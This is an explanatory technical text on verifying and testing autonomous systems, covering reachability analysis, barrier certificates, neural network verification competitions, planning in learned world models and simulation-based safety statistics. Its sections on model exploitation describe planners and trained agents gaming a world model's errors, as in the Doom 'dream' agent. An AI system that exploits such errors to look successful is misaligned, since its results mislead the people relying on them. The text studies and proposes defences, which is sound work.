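A reachability tool, unlike a theorem prover, does not need an invariant. It starts with a set of states and computes an enclosure, which contains every state the system could reach from them up to a time limit. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe region, the system is safe in the model for that long. For example, suppose the cart starts 12 to 12.5 m from the obstacle at 9.8 to 10 m/s and holds its speed for one decision interval. It is then between 11 and 11.52 m away. If it then brakes fully, it stops between 1 and 1.92 m short of the obstacle.

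Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 systems controlled by neural networks. In one system, a car follows another at about 30 m/s, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses the following car's acceleration every 0.1 s. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, took about three seconds to prove that when the car in front brakes suddenly, the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, for every starting state in the given ranges. CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it checks that run with reachability analysis, because rounding errors could have produced a false alarm. If it finds none, it attempts a proof.

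Another test system is a version of ACAS X in which nine small networks replace the table. The pilot can respond to each advisory with one of several accelerations, but CORA checked only one at each step. Assuming the middle acceleration every time, it proved the aircraft safe over ten steps for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second, and found near collisions at 25.5 and 28.5. Assuming the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer to the intruder, only the descent at 19.5 feet per second was safe. Each result took less than a quarter of a second. The safety proofs hold only for pilots who respond in the assumed way.

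### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is zero or more in every permitted starting state, negative in every unsafe state, and unable to become negative during any permitted motion. For the cart, 2*Bd* − *v*² is such a function. Unlike a reachable set, a barrier certificate guarantees safety with no time limit, and other people can check it without repeating the search that produced it. Finding one can be difficult, so engineers usually fix the general form of the function, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and have a computer search for suitable coefficients. If the computer finds none, a more complicated function might still work.

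Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but they then have to prove that it meets the conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for neural network verifiers that includes this task. The certificate, the controller and the equations of motion are combined into one network, and the verifier has to check the conditions throughout a bounded space of two to six dimensions. A related task concerns a quadrotor drone and a function whose value must keep falling as the drone settles. In that task, the equations of motion are a small network trained to imitate the drone, so a successful proof applies to that network rather than to the drone itself.

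### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker can compute the probability of a collision, which none of these methods gives, if the engineer supplies a model with a finite number of states and a probability for each transition. Suppose the cart approaches at 10 m/s and takes readings at 12.5, 11.5 and 10.5 m. It brakes at the first reading that succeeds, and each reading fails with probability 0.01. The checker works backwards from 9.5 m, where a collision is certain if the cart has not braked. The probability of a collision is therefore 0.01 before the reading at 10.5 m, 0.01 × 0.01 before the one at 11.5 m, and one in a million before the one at 12.5 m. The checker needs only three multiplications to get this figure, while estimating it from random runs would take millions of them.

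As with the two sensors and the cloud of dust, this assumes that the failures are independent. If a failed reading makes the next one fail with probability 0.5, the answer rises to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. The model can also include choices without probabilities, such as a planner's decisions. The checker can then calculate the highest probability of a collision that any sequence of choices could produce.

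This method has to divide continuous quantities into a finite number of steps, which introduces errors, and the number of states multiplies with every quantity added. According to Jeannin and colleagues, Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used it to calculate the probability of several undesirable events in a model based on the design of ACAS X. Their model divided the aircraft's motion into steps much as the designers' model had, so it contained errors from that simplification.

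### Verifying neural networks

If a network controls the cart, the proof must also cover the network. Suppose a tiny network calculates the braking command as *r*(*x*) − *r*(*x* − 1), where *x* is how many metres the distance has fallen below 12 m, and *r* replaces negative numbers with zero. A command of 1 means full braking, and a negative command means acceleration. For *x* between 0 and 2, the command is always between 0 and 1. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a range of 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second. From these ranges it can show only that the command lies between −1 and 2, which does not rule out acceleration.

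The verifier can solve this by splitting the range at *x* = 1. Below 1, the second term is zero, so the command equals *x*. Above 1, the command is *x* − (*x* − 1), which equals 1. The best programs in the 2026 competition combine such splitting with fast calculations of upper and lower bounds, mostly on graphics processors. The number of possible cases can double with each additional neuron.

The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total. The table shows six of these benchmarks.

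| Benchmark | Networks | Property to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45, with 300 neurons each | Turn advice for aircraft stays within set limits for given ranges of five inputs | 186 |
| Cersyve | 12, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | A neural safety certificate meets its conditions throughout a bounded space | 12 |
| ML4ACOPF | 9, with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | Proposed settings for a power grid break its physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 69 |
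| ViT | 2, with about 70,000 parameters | An image keeps its label when every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 1, with 3.6 million parameters | An image keeps its label after small changes | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 1, with 138 million parameters | An image keeps its label when between one and all 150,528 values change | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. This is a high proportion, but the teams that enter programs vote on which benchmarks to include in the main track. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which are often less than two minutes per problem. One contributor tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with image classifiers trained to be robust, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The program failed to finish about 5% of them overall, and 14% for the hardest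 network. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since it may be easier to analyse the effect of changing one pixel of an image on a huge network than the effect of changing every pixel on a small one.

Most of the properties concern only a network's inputs and outputs. Sasaki and colleagues contrast this with their own competition, which puts the network in a loop with the equations of a car or an aircraft. The tools can then prove that there is no collision, but only for much smaller networks.

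The verifiers themselves make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list answers that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample: 955 from an early prototype called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Some benchmarks have known answers or hidden counterexamples to expose such errors. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, has no errors on the list, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Rounding is another difficulty, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the real network runs with limited precision. The organisers eventually want to require programs to produce proofs that others can check, as theorem provers do.

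### When no proof appears, or the wrong one does

When a proof attempt fails, the system may be unsafe, or the engineer may not have found the right invariant. Sometimes the unfinished proof shows which. The proof for the faulty controller described earlier fails because 10² ≤ 10(*d* − 1) is false for distances between 10.99 and 11 m, and the inequality also gives the correct threshold, 11 m. Other failures are harder to interpret. Jeannin and colleagues found more than 10 billion encounters in which no available advice met their conditions. Because the conditions are stricter than necessary, some of these encounters may be harmless, but the proof does not show which.

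The usual problem with reachability tools is that the enclosure becomes too large to be useful. In the 2026 comparison, CORA reached no verdict on a spacecraft that must limit its speed as it docks. Its simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time". The weight on a spring shows how this can happen. If its position is plotted against its speed, suitably scaled, a square of possible states rotates without growing. A tool that can store only upright boxes has to draw a larger box around the rotated square and start the next step from that box. With steps of 0.1 s, the box grows by 18% each time and is five times as wide after a second. CORA and its competitors use more flexible shapes, which delays the problem but does not always prevent it.

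One remedy is to prove safety for a smaller set of starting states. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA completed the proof only after its developers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original set. Another remedy is to train the network to be easier to verify. On a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and about two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states.

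A proof can also succeed without showing that the system is safe. Safety theorems have the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe", which is true whenever the assumptions are false. Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that the strongest push on the car is weaker than its brakes. This assumption fails on an icy ramp where the brakes deliver 1 m/s² and the slope pushes at 2 m/s². A prover would still accept the theorem with these numbers, but the car would slide into the obstacle.

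Such errors can also occur in the program. The conditions after the & sign define a region that the motion may not leave. If an engineer adds *d* > 0 there, every run in the model ends before a collision, and even a controller that only accelerates can be proved safe. Leaving out the option to brake has a similar effect, because a run then ends as soon as *G* fails. The ACAS X model avoids this by always letting the system keep its current advice. An engineer can look for such errors by proving that at least one run does something useful, such as stopping near the loading bay, or by removing the brakes from the model and checking that the proof then fails.

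## Planning in a fast approximate simulator

The condition *G* from the cart's proof determines when the cart may accelerate, but not which permitted action will get a load to its bay soonest. A planner may need thousands of rollouts to choose one action, and many approximate simulators can run them quickly enough. However, the simulator's errors grow over a rollout, and a planner that compares enough plans will tend to pick one that those errors make look better than it is.

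### Kinds of simulator

A physics engine calculates motion from equations that engineers have written, with approximations for difficult parts such as friction and contact. Engineers may fit a few numbers, such as the weight of a load, to measurements, but the engine learns nothing else from data. Each step is quick to compute. When Todorov, Erez and Tassa introduced the engine MuJoCo in 2012, they reported about 400,000 evaluations of the equations of motion per second on a 12-core computer, for a humanoid figure with 18 degrees of freedom. The planner receives the whole simulated state as numbers, so it can read the cart's distance to the obstacle directly. However, the simulated warehouse contains only what somebody has put into it.

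A latent world model learns its own compressed description of a scene. One network, the encoder, turns a camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network, the predictor, calculates the next latent state from the current one and an action. Each step takes one pass through the predictor, and because the model doesn't generate images, a graphics processor can evaluate hundreds of candidate plans together. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel (LeWM) are downloadable models that work this way. Given an image of the goal, the planner prefers plans whose final predicted latent state is close to the goal image's latent state. No number in the latent state has to correspond to the distance to an obstacle, so an assessor who wants that distance has to train another network to estimate it, and that network will make its own errors.

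A video-generating model learns to predict what the camera will see, including how objects look and move. Many such models start each frame as random noise and remove it in several passes through a large network. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which uses four passes per frame and produces 21 frames per second on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres. The planner receives a sequence of frames, or their compressed form, and needs a separate way to judge whether they show success.

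Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates explorable worlds from text, runs at 24 frames per second and remembers what a place looked like for about a minute (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). In a test described in the same source, SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual worlds, pursued goals in the generated worlds by sending navigation commands. Its successor, Genie 4, announced in October 2026, adds sound and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). It keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, warns that objects can still change or drift and that the model cannot reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, which would limit its use for assessing a cart in a particular warehouse.

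Real-time speed is fast enough for a person at a keyboard but too slow for a planner. At 24 frames per second, the model takes about two seconds to simulate the next two seconds, while the cart has to choose an action every tenth of a second. The actions are also coarse. In one robotics experiment, DeepMind had the language model Gemini 4 Argon write a plan and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions. Captions may be precise enough to compare "pick up the box first" with "clear the table first", but not to compare braking at 4 m/s² with braking at 5 m/s².

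*World Action Planner* (2026) and *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) both give a video model more exact information about a robot's action by drawing a picture of where the arm will be and using it as input instead of a list of joint commands. *World Action Planner* argues that a list of commands makes it hard for a network to separate the robot's own movement from its effects on the surroundings, so the predictions generalise poorly to new movements. With the picture, an ordinary geometric calculation supplies the arm's movement, and the network has to learn only how the scene responds.

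### Searching for a plan

Suppose the cart is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 m from the obstacle, and should stop on a mark one metre in front of it. A common way to plan this is the cross-entropy method:

1. The planner draws 300 random sequences of accelerations, each covering the next three seconds.
2. It runs each sequence through the model, which gives 300 rollouts.
3. It gives each rollout a cost, here the distance between the cart's final position and the mark, plus a large penalty for touching the obstacle. A cart that brakes immediately stops four metres short of the mark. One that rolls on for 0.4 s before braking stops exactly on it, and one that waits 0.6 s hits the obstacle.
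4. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, calculates their average and spread at each moment, and draws 300 new sequences from around that average. It repeats this for 30 rounds.
5. It carries out the first action of the final average, takes a new sensor reading and starts again.

The numbers 300 and 30 come from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which used them with DINO-WM and LeWM. Each plan has five steps, each covering a block of five actions, so a single search takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions. MuJoCo could evaluate its humanoid that many times in about a tenth of a second. A video model that produces 21 frames per second would need 36 minutes to generate 45,000 frames one after another, although batching would shorten this.

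Planning again after every few actions, which engineers call model predictive control, corrects some of the model's errors. Wall is a simulated task in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. In the version of the test that allowed replanning, DINO-WM's first plan succeeded on 54% of the problems, and a second plan, made from wherever the first had left the agent, raised that to 88%. Replanning works only if the agent can recover from the first plan, so it doesn't help if the cart's first plan ends in the obstacle.

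### Training a policy inside the model

Developers can use rollouts to train a policy, a network that turns the current situation directly into an action, so the agent doesn't have to search before every action. *RENEW* (2026) explains that the agent needs much less real experience because it improves on synthetic experience.

Hafner and colleagues used Dreamer 4 to train a policy for the video game Minecraft without letting it play the game. They started with 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including every mouse movement and key press. First, the network learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Next, it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they had completed a task, such as cutting down a tree. Finally, they trained the policy in rollouts that the model generated, making actions more likely if they led to more predicted reward than expected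 and less likely if they led to less. The main network stayed frozen during this phase, so the training could not change the simulated world.

The policy then played 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. A policy that was trained only to imitate human players, and that started from Google's much more extensively pretrained Gemma 3, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 evidently learned something from practicing inside the model that carried over to the real game, though its play is still far from reliable.

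Dreamer 4 could have learned mostly from video with no record of the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but supplied actions for only 100 hours of it, the model gained 85% to 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image similarity. V-JEPA 2, a latent model from Meta, relies on the same effect. According to Buntz (2025), in *Google’s Genie 3 breaks through the real-time barrier for AI world models*, it learned from more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot data. Developers can therefore use huge collections of video, but what the model learns about the effects of actions depends on a small set of recordings that include actions.

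A trained policy needs no search when it acts, so it can respond quickly even if its training simulator was slow. A planner is easier to adapt. If the brakes wear, an engineer can change one number in its physics engine and the next plan will allow for it, but a policy may need more training. An assessor may prefer the policy because it is a fixed network that she can test or, if it is small enough, verify with the tools described earlier, whereas a planner's action also depends on the model and on a random search.

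### How errors grow along a rollout

If a simulator assumes that the cart's brakes deliver 5.1 m/s² when they actually deliver 5, its predicted position is wrong by half a millimetre after one step of 0.1 s. After two seconds, or 20 steps, it is wrong by about 20 cm, which is 400 times as much. The error in speed grows at every step, so each step adds more to the error in position than the one before.

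In general, suppose every step adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies the existing error by at most *L*. After *H* steps, the error is at most

*ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹)

If *L* is 0.9, as it might be for a swinging door with a damper, the total never exceeds 10*ε*. After 50 steps, the total can reach 50*ε* if *L* is 1, and about 1,164*ε* if *L* is 1.1, as it might be for a pole balanced on its end. Proving values for *ε* and *L* would give an engineer a sound bound on the simulator's error. Developers normally measure a trained network's average error on test recordings, which is not an upper bound.

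Contact makes the problem worse because a tiny difference can change what happens next. If a gripper closes two millimetres too far to the left, the box may stay on the shelf. A rollout that shows the gripper lifting the box will then be wrong in every later frame.

Learned models also accumulate errors during a rollout. They are trained to predict from real frames, but in a rollout they predict from their own output, which contains flaws that the training data did not. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this accumulation of errors makes generating a world frame by frame harder than generating a whole video at once. Hafner and colleagues saw an extreme case in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After a player placed a few blocks, large structures that nobody had built soon appeared around them.

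Dreamer 4 limits the buildup of errors in two ways. It adds a little noise to the earlier frames before predicting the next one, so that small flaws in them matter less. It also measures its training error on the clean frame rather than on the direction from noise to frame, which would leave fine-grained errors that build up. The second change alone cut a standard measure of the difference between generated and real videos from 326 to 151. But the model works from only the last 9.6 seconds, so an obstacle that is out of view for longer may be missing when the camera turns back.

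### Why planners find errors

Planning selects for errors that make a plan look good, so errors matter more than they would if they affected good and bad plans equally. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each contains an independent, normally distributed error. The plan with the highest estimate is then overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.5 for ten plans and 4.9 for a million. If the cart's predicted stopping points have a standard deviation of 20 cm, the best-looking of 1,000 plans seems about 65 cm better than it is.

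Real errors are rarely independent, because similar plans share them. This can help, since an error that affects every plan equally does not change their order. But once a search finds a plan that benefits from an error, it can look nearby for plans that benefit more. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes how such a search can favour unfamiliar inputs where the model's predictions are too optimistic.

In a well-known early case, described in *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. The training took place entirely inside a learned model of the game, which they called the agent's dream. The agent learned to move in ways that often kept the monsters in the dream from firing. At the least random setting, agents survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than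 an agent that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the dream more random, and therefore harder to exploit. Agents trained at the best setting lasted 918 steps in the dream and 1,092 in the game. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term "model exploitation" became established after *World Models* and later work by Janner and colleagues.

Tian and colleagues show that current latent models have the same weakness. They interrupted the search after every round and carried out the best plan so far. On Wall with DINO-WM, the plan reached the goal in 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that the search had solved at some point.

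Early in a search, the candidates differ widely, so the real differences between them outweigh the prediction errors. As the candidates become more alike, the choice of the best one depends increasingly on those errors. After ten rounds, about 85% of the predicted cost difference between two candidates remained when Tian and colleagues carried them out. After 20 rounds, 44% remained.

The effect varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those it failed on none.

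On Wall, the model's predicted cost was hardly better than guessing at identifying which plans would fail. Nearly all the failing plans ended in a predicted state that looked as realistic as a real frame, so several methods for spotting unfamiliar predictions also did poorly, and an engineer watching these rollouts would probably have approved them.

Trained planners can exploit a model's errors too. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) examined failures on a task where a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The world model, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it, so the planner could succeed in the model without learning to grasp accurately.

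### Accurate predictions and physical laws

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the pictures, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. DINO-WM learned both rates and predicted half the true change in the agent's position, yet its error on held-out data, the usual test of accuracy, looked normal. When they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate of the final plans rose from 39% to 82%.

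In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video generation models on simple videos of moving and colliding shapes that followed exactly known laws. The models predicted almost perfectly when a test resembled the training videos. They handled new combinations of familiar objects better as the training data became more varied. But they failed on speeds and sizes outside the training range, and larger models and more data did not fix this. When trained only on slow and fast balls, with a wide gap between the two speeds, the models tended to turn medium-speed balls into slow or fast ones. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule.

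In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' future positions accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravity. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense and differed between groups of solar systems.

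The two studies used small models trained from scratch on artificial data, and Dreamer 4 gives more encouraging results. Hafner and colleagues found that a person acting inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis. They also trained a version on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but supplied actions for only one. In the other two, which look very different, the model still achieved 76% to 80% of the accuracy gain that full action data would have brought. However, an earlier version trained without video of those dimensions predicted them poorly, which fits with Kang and colleagues' results.

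A planner does not need Newton's law if its predictions are accurate for every plan it considers. The cart could brake safely using a table of measured stopping distances, as long as the table covered its speed and load. But a search includes plans that nobody has recorded, and an assessor has to judge situations that nobody has tested. Unlike the cart's equations, a model that imitates its nearest examples gives us no reason to trust its predictions between or beyond those examples.

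### Remedies and their limits

Planners can use short rollouts, which leave less time for errors to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites earlier work showing that a shorter planning horizon can also stop a planner from relying on accidental shortcuts in a model learned from little data. But a short rollout can end before the harm occurs. If the cart is 10.5 m from the obstacle and keeps moving at 10 m/s, a one-second rollout ends half a metre short and shows no collision, although the cart can no longer avoid one. Planners therefore often add an estimate of what happens after the rollout ends. Dreamer 4 has a separate network output for this estimate, which can also be wrong.

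An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, for example ones that started from different random values. Where the models disagree, their predictions are probably unreliable, so the planner penalizes plans for disagreement. This can catch errors due to chance or a lack of data, but not errors that all the models share. For example, five networks trained only on stops on dry floors may all predict the same short stopping distance on a wet one. Running five models also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

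Tian and colleagues propose a penalty that uses only one world model. A small extra network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates which action would lead from one to the other. If the planned action differs from this estimate, the method penalizes the plan. For example, if a plan commands a cart to accelerate but the predicted states show it slowing down, the network would estimate a braking action, which doesn't match the plan. When the two states are five actions apart, the network estimates only the sum of those actions, because the individual actions can't be determined from the two states. This "round-trip check" increases planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%.

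The table compares several remedies that Tian and colleagues tested without replanning. TwoRoom is another navigation task, and Cube is the robot arm task.

| Change to the search | Success on Wall | Success on Cube | Success on TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| Only actions within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
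| Stopping at the round that did best on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

More computation helped little and sometimes made the plans worse. Restricting the actions helped on Wall, where the failing plans used unusually large actions. It did not help on Cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

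Even with the round-trip check, the final plan on Wall failed 10% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The check can also miss some errors. For example, if the model correctly shows the arm moving but wrongly shows the cube following it, the extra network may still recover the right action. Any penalty can also steer the planner away from good plans. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, the success rate of a third model, JEPA-WM, fell from 67% to 52% with the check. Tian and colleagues recommend the check only for planners that tend to replace working plans with failing ones.

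Hafner and colleagues reduced the risk of exploitation in two ways when they trained Dreamer 4. They penalised the policy for moving far from what human players did, since the model was trained on the results of the players' actions. The stronger this penalty, the less the policy can improve on the players. They also left a selection of recordings with many successes out of the model's training data, so that the model would not predict success too readily.

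Developers can also correct the model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* ran the trained planner, trained the world model further on recordings of the results, including failures, and then retrained the planner in the corrected model. On the harder set of cube problems, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another model, PLDM. The corrected model was also much less likely to predict that a cube was attached to a gripper that had missed it. The paper leaves open when exploitation will return, since the retrained planner can find new errors. The method also requires failures to learn from. Missing a cube is harmless, but the cart's engineers cannot collect collisions with people to correct their simulator.

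## Getting safety evidence from simulated runs

An assessor can use the same kinds of simulator to support a claim such as *the cart collides on at most one trip in a million*. She needs many runs, and she has to sample them in a way that lets her infer the collision rate.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the cart collides with probability *p* on each simulated trip, independently of the others. The probability of *n* trips without a collision is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a million, the probability of 3.0 million trips without a collision would be only 5%. So an assessor who fixes the number of trips in advance and sees no collision in 3.0 million can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million. In general, *n* trips without a collision give a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

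Even a safe cart can fail this test. If its true rate is one collision in two million trips, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3.0 million trips without a collision. An assessor needs 4.7 million trips to allow one collision and 6.3 million to allow two. She also has to decide how many to allow before the test begins. If she extends the test whenever the cart fails it, an unsafe cart will have more than a 5% chance of passing.

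The formula also assumes that nobody used the same runs to choose the plan. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 candidate plans on 3.0 million simulated trips each, and every plan has a true collision rate of one in a million trips. About 50 will have a clean record by luck, and the developer will pick one of them. A union bound allows for this by adding up the candidates' chances of a clean record by luck. Keeping the total at 5% limits each candidate's chance to 0.05/1,000, which raises the number of clean runs needed to 9.9 million per candidate. Choosing a plan with a modest number of runs and then testing it on 3.0 million fresh ones takes far fewer runs. Fresh runs remove the effect of luck but not of model exploitation, since the same simulator will repeat the error that made the plan look good.

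A real cart that makes a trip every 20 seconds would need almost two years to make 3.0 million trips. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time would need about 17 hours. Real-world testing would take even longer for self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the same formula to work out how far they would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and the developers want to measure its fatality rate to within 20%, they have to wait for about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same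 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods.

Waymo (2026), Alphabet's self-driving car company, now reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. That is ample for comparing injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, but still short of the 275 million needed for deaths. The total also covers many versions of the software, while the formula applies to a single version. In a simulator, developers can test every new version on the same trips.

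### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

Failures are rare in random runs of a safe system, so importance sampling makes them more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the count. The earlier cart crashes only if three distance readings in a row fail. Each fails independently with probability 0.01, so the true probability of a collision is one in a million. If the assessor raises the failure probability of each reading to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a collision. She weights each of these runs by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one, which is (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million. If 125 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, her estimate is 0.125 times this weight, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 8%. She would need about 143 million ordinary runs to be as accurate. Because all the collisions have the same weight, she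 can also calculate an upper bound of about 1.15 in a million at 95% confidence.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the assessor overlooks a way of failing. Suppose the cart also crashes on the patch of oil from the earlier example, which it meets on one trip in 100,000, and she leaves that probability unchanged. There is a 99% chance that none of her 1,000 runs contains any oil. Her estimate will then stay near one in a million, with the same small standard error, while the true probability is 11 times as high. Her upper bound is also wrong, because she assumed that every collision would have a tiny weight, but a run in which the cart braked at the first reading and slid on oil would have a weight of about 2.

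Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the simulator's probabilities. The assessor starts 10,000 trips, and about 100 of them miss the first reading. She saves the simulator's state at that point in each of the 100, makes 10,000 copies in total, and continues each copy with fresh random numbers. About 100 copies miss the second reading. She copies these the same way, and about 100 of the new copies miss the third. Multiplying the three fractions gives a failure probability of about one in a million, from 30,000 partial trips. Splitting does not require weights, so she can use it with a simulator whose internal probabilities she doesn't know, as long as she can save its state and restart it. But it needs recognisable stages between normal operation and failure, so it would not help with the oil, which turns a normal trip into a crash without warning.

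Both methods estimate a probability in the simulator, and that estimate is only as good as the simulator's model of how often events occur. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, mention earlier work that used importance sampling to give statistical confidence in the safety of a self-driving policy. They caution that the real mix of driving environments is difficult to reproduce in simulation, which can bias the guarantee.

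### Searching for failures

An assessor who doesn't yet know how the cart can fail has to search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, one of the techniques in the survey by Corso and colleagues, a second program tries to make the cart crash by choosing a disturbance at each step, such as a missed reading or a slippery patch of floor. It receives a reward if the cart crashes and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance, usually the logarithm of its probability. Over many runs, it learns to cause crashes with the least unusual events. Three missed readings have a combined log probability of −13.8 and a patch of oil has −11.5, so the program should settle on the oil, which the importance sampling missed. The assessor can then make oil more frequent in the importance sampling simulation as well, which would raise her estimate to about 11 in a million.

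The most likely failure may still account for only a small part of the risk. If the cart could also crash in 1,000 other ways, each with a probability of one in a million, those crashes would together be 100 times as likely as a crash caused by the oil.

A formal specification can guide the search for failures even if nobody can prove that the system meets it. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with some random details. A short Scenic program could place a box between 12 and 30 metres ahead of the cart, add a shelf beside the track, and have a person step out from behind the shelf at a random moment. Each run of the program produces a different scene for a simulator to run. VerifAI, a toolkit from some of the same researchers, combines such a program with a simulator and a specification in temporal logic, and searches for scenes in which the system violates the specification.

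To guide the search, VerifAI turns the specification into a score. For the formula "the distance is always above zero", the score of a rollout is the smallest distance in it. A cart that stops 40 cm from the obstacle scores 0.4, and a cart that hits it scores zero or less. The faulty controller described earlier crashes on about one random run in 100. Depending on where the cart starts, it either stops up to 99 cm short of the obstacle or would need up to 1 cm more room to stop than it has. A search that tries ten starting points, looks more closely around the one with the lowest score, and repeats this will usually find a crash within a few dozen runs. If the simulator reported only "crash" or "no crash", the first ten runs would probably all be "no crash", and the search couldn't tell where to look next.

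The 3/*n* formula does not apply to such a search, because the runs are not random trips. If a search makes 10,000 runs and finds no crash, the assessor cannot conclude that the cart crashes on fewer than three trips in 10,000. The search may have spent all its runs on trips similar to one near miss. Finding a crash is firmer evidence, but only that the cart can crash in the simulator. The search can exploit the simulator's errors, as a planner can, so somebody has to reproduce the crash with real equipment or a more accurate model before redesigning the cart.

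### Testing robots inside video models

Many robots act on camera images, so an assessor needs a simulator that can produce them. Real trials are slow, and a small number of them provide little evidence about a robot's success rate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent trials could have a true success rate as low as 83.2%, and that reliably distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 trials of each. Even more are needed if the trials are correlated, as they may be when they share an operator or a setup.

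In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a video generator could stand in for the real robot. They further trained Google's text-to-video model Veo 2 on robot recordings so that it could predict what four cameras would show as two robot arms moved through a given series of positions. Each test starts from real camera images of a table. The policy uses these images to choose the robot's movements for the next second, Veo generates the resulting frames, and the policy responds to those frames. After eight seconds, a person judges from the video whether the robot has completed the task.

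The researchers used Veo to simulate eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. They then compared the results with real trials. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials. The predicted success rates ranked the versions accurately but were lower than the real rates, so a developer could use them to choose between two versions but not to state how often either would succeed.

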